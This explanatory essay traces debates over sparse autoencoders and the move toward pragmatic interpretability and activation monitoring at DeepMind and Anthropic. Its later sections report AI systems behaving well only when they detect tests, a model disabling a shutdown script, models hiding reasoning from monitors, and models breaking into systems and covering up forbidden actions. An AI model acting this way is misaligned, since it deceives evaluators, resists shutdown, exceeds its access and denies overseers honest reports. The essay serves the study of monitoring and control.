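They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of these looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

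The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features they did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. One possible reason was that the SAEs had never been trained on real conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

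The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This lowered the score by at most about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training. The information the SAEs had lost therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison. The correction probably helped the ordinary probes too, making the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had found similar mistakes by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest, so the team thought they could have found this one without SAEs.

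They also found a fault in how researchers average the scores of automatic labels. The usual average counts every feature equally, however often it fires. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 features that each fire on one token in 10,000 and have a label score of 0.9. Another 100 features fire on half of all tokens and have a score of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.89, but someone who looks at the features active on a typical token will find mostly meaningless ones. The team recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

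Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is how often feature i fires and sᵢ is its score. In this example it gives 0.12.

### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues say the probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough on their own to make them change course. Other researchers had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at classifying text, removing dangerous knowledge from a model and steering its behavior. Most of the successes that included a fair comparison involved narrow tasks or very simple concepts. An Anthropic team had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt and found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The DeepMind team tried the same method and gained little.

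They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the alternatives. They now thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still planned to use SAEs as a tool while studying how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason before answering.

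This argument depends on the tasks being fair tests of SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that they were in an exchange on X that was later copied to the forum.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had said that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better at detecting harmful intent. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe. If recognizing harmful intent takes 200 small clues, a perfect SAE could have a feature for each, but a probe limited to 20 features would still miss most of the evidence. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is not a question about SAEs.

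A reader of the post raised the related objection that the model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not quite the same. A good SAE should find the model's concept, whereas an ordinary probe is trained on the human one and so has an advantage on data that people labeled. The reader suggested testing whether SAE features predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request.

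Nanda answered that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known flaws in SAEs, such as missing features and feature absorption. Nanda would have been happy with SAE probes that performed nearly as well as ordinary probes, but they did much worse. Nanda argued that either the model had no concept of harmful intent or the SAEs had failed to find it, and that either way SAEs were less useful for a task people care about. Nanda agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks and asked for suggestions.

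Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure doesn't show that the decomposition is bad. The reconstruction experiment is better evidence, because its probes could use the whole reconstruction and still did worse. It shows that the SAEs were incomplete, but not that their features were meaningless.

Many researchers had hoped SAEs would give a full and accurate list of everything a model represents, and Marks agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping activations, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague understanding should already be useful. For example, Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicts people's professions, without any data labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that this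 made the result less impressive, but still thought the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

Marks drew a harsher conclusion than the DeepMind team in one respect. Marks argued that using a linear probe only to classify prompts, without studying the direction it found, is ordinary machine learning rather than interpretability. The fact that probes outperformed sparse autoencoders should therefore lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, mostly agreed, and had already moved toward evaluations and other uses of model internals.

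### Casper's engineering tests

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had asked for this kind of test two years earlier. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts that began in February 2023, Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical problems, and compare them with other tools for the same job. One suggested test was to plant flaws in a network and see whether a tool helps people find them. Casper and colleagues built such a benchmark the same year, hiding 12 flaws in an image classifier.

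The sequence had some effect on the Google DeepMind team, by the team's own account. Its December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Casper and several others for making these points first and influencing the team's thinking. It also names Casper among people outside the big AI companies who had argued for a similar approach.

Casper's influence was slow. Widespread enthusiasm for SAEs began in late 2023, after his first posts, and the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs without the practical tests he had called for. Its researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. They now consider this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Casper's argument may have helped them interpret their results or choose the next tests, but it did not prevent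 the mistake he had warned about.

Casper was also not a complete outsider by 2025. That January, Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with Nanda and Conmy from DeepMind and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey from Anthropic. The DeepMind team's March post refers readers to the paper for a longer list of problems with SAEs.

### Is the whole approach misguided?

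Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a much broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 essay. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that researchers should not expect to explain them by working up from their smallest parts. They counted SAEs as the latest in a line of methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed, and cited DeepMind's decision as evidence. They recommended starting from patterns across many activations that correspond to large-scale properties, such as honesty, and using those patterns to monitor and control models.

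The DeepMind results support only part of this. They show that one way of breaking activations into parts did worse than a simple linear probe on some useful tasks. They don't rule out all such methods, and a linear probe finds a single direction without explaining how the model uses it. Hendrycks had also helped develop the top-down approach that the essay recommends. The essay could not have caused the March decision because it came out two months later, but Hendrycks had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities.

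The DeepMind team moved closer to this position over the year. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The team was slightly less pessimistic in its statement, writing that complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach but might work with enough time, and that some researchers should keep trying.

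### Choosing problems before methods

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned the decision about SAEs into a general policy. The team would start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems, choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy, and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, probing and steering. It would turn to more complicated methods only if those failed.

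The main example comes from Anthropic. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior before release, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become good at noticing tests and was behaving well during them. Lindsey's team computed a steering vector, a direction in the activations that represents being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran:

h′ = h − αv

where h is the activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. With the awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it, although the DeepMind team had once expected SAEs to make this sort of steering easier. The subtraction might also have introduced some of the bad behavior. The DeepMind researchers thought this unlikely here but said it needs checking.

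They gave two other reasons for the change. Newer models do more things worth investigating, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and many existing interpretability methods work poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. In one case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They didn't need to look at its activations, because its written reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing its math problems took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

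One commenter objected that nobody can plan major discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. Another reply, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that if every project has to beat a simple baseline, work will survive because it wins the comparison rather than because it helps people understand models. This risk is real, but the team's year of improving reconstruction scores is evidence that research without such comparisons can also go wrong.

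The approach was still a minority one in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers worked on it, while Wiblin estimated that hundreds of people worked in mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

### Who kept using SAEs?

The DeepMind team itself kept working on SAEs. In December 2025, three weeks after its pragmatic statement, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for other researchers. It still considered SAEs good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers it supervised had used them to find that language models have features for whether they recognize a person or thing. Strengthening these features could make a model invent facts about unknown people, or claim not to know the answer to easy questions.

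Anthropic also kept using learned features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose. On 129 questions, the hint reduced accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that finds features across several layers, and found a single feature related to refusing. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature affects the behavior, though a steering vector made from a few prompts might have had the same effect.

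By 2026 Anthropic also had a competing way to read activations without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description:

h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. Like an SAE, the method encodes an activation in a form people can inspect, but it uses sentences instead of a list of labeled features. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Subhash Kantamneni, first author on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Marks worked on the method.

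The new method can produce fluent descriptions that are convincing but not faithful, which is a long-standing problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithfulness. They checked their case studies with other methods and tested whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with the descriptions than with the baselines. This test is much closer to what Casper had asked for than a reconstruction score is.

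Cammarata, who is more optimistic about understanding networks, raised another challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If the same is true of language models, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

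In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this an important advance but thought some of the excitement was excessive. Researchers outside interpretability were often much more enthusiastic than those in the field. A neuron with one main function can still have minor ones that matter, so the finding does not yet make SAEs unnecessary.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of course on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

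Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was going well. Tools for this translation are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. They are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other models had also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did.

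The team still does basic research and develops new tools. One of these, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, calculate these gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that had done badly in the randomization tests on saliency maps. They report that their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

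### Critics, internal tests or better methods?

The DeepMind team's own tests seem to have mattered most in its decision. The team doubted that it could have reached its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence without testing them on practical tasks. Published results from other groups also mattered, because they made it harder to blame SAEs' poor performance on one badly chosen task. That outside work was not entirely separate from DeepMind, though, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan, both on the DeepMind team, had also co-written *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

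The critiques based on random baselines probably mattered little. Korznikov and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, after both DeepMind statements. Heap and colleagues' paper on random networks was available in time to influence them, but Smith and colleagues thought it clear that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. They lowered their expectations because SAEs performed worse than linear probes.

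The evidence therefore included comparisons with competing methods from the start. If ordinary probes had been bad at detecting harmful requests, the same SAE scores might have looked like progress. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide from September 2026, likewise says researchers lost confidence in feature dictionaries partly because they lost to simpler methods, different teams' features did not match, and the labels turned out to be too neat.

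The case that outside critics caused Anthropic's change is weaker. Its team had its own evidence that full explanations were hard to reach, and it had a promising alternative, which was to translate activations into text. Marks had also been asking since at least 2024 what a partial understanding could be used for. Even if SAEs had worked as well as people hoped, models that reason silently and break into real systems would have given Anthropic a strong reason to prioritize monitoring.
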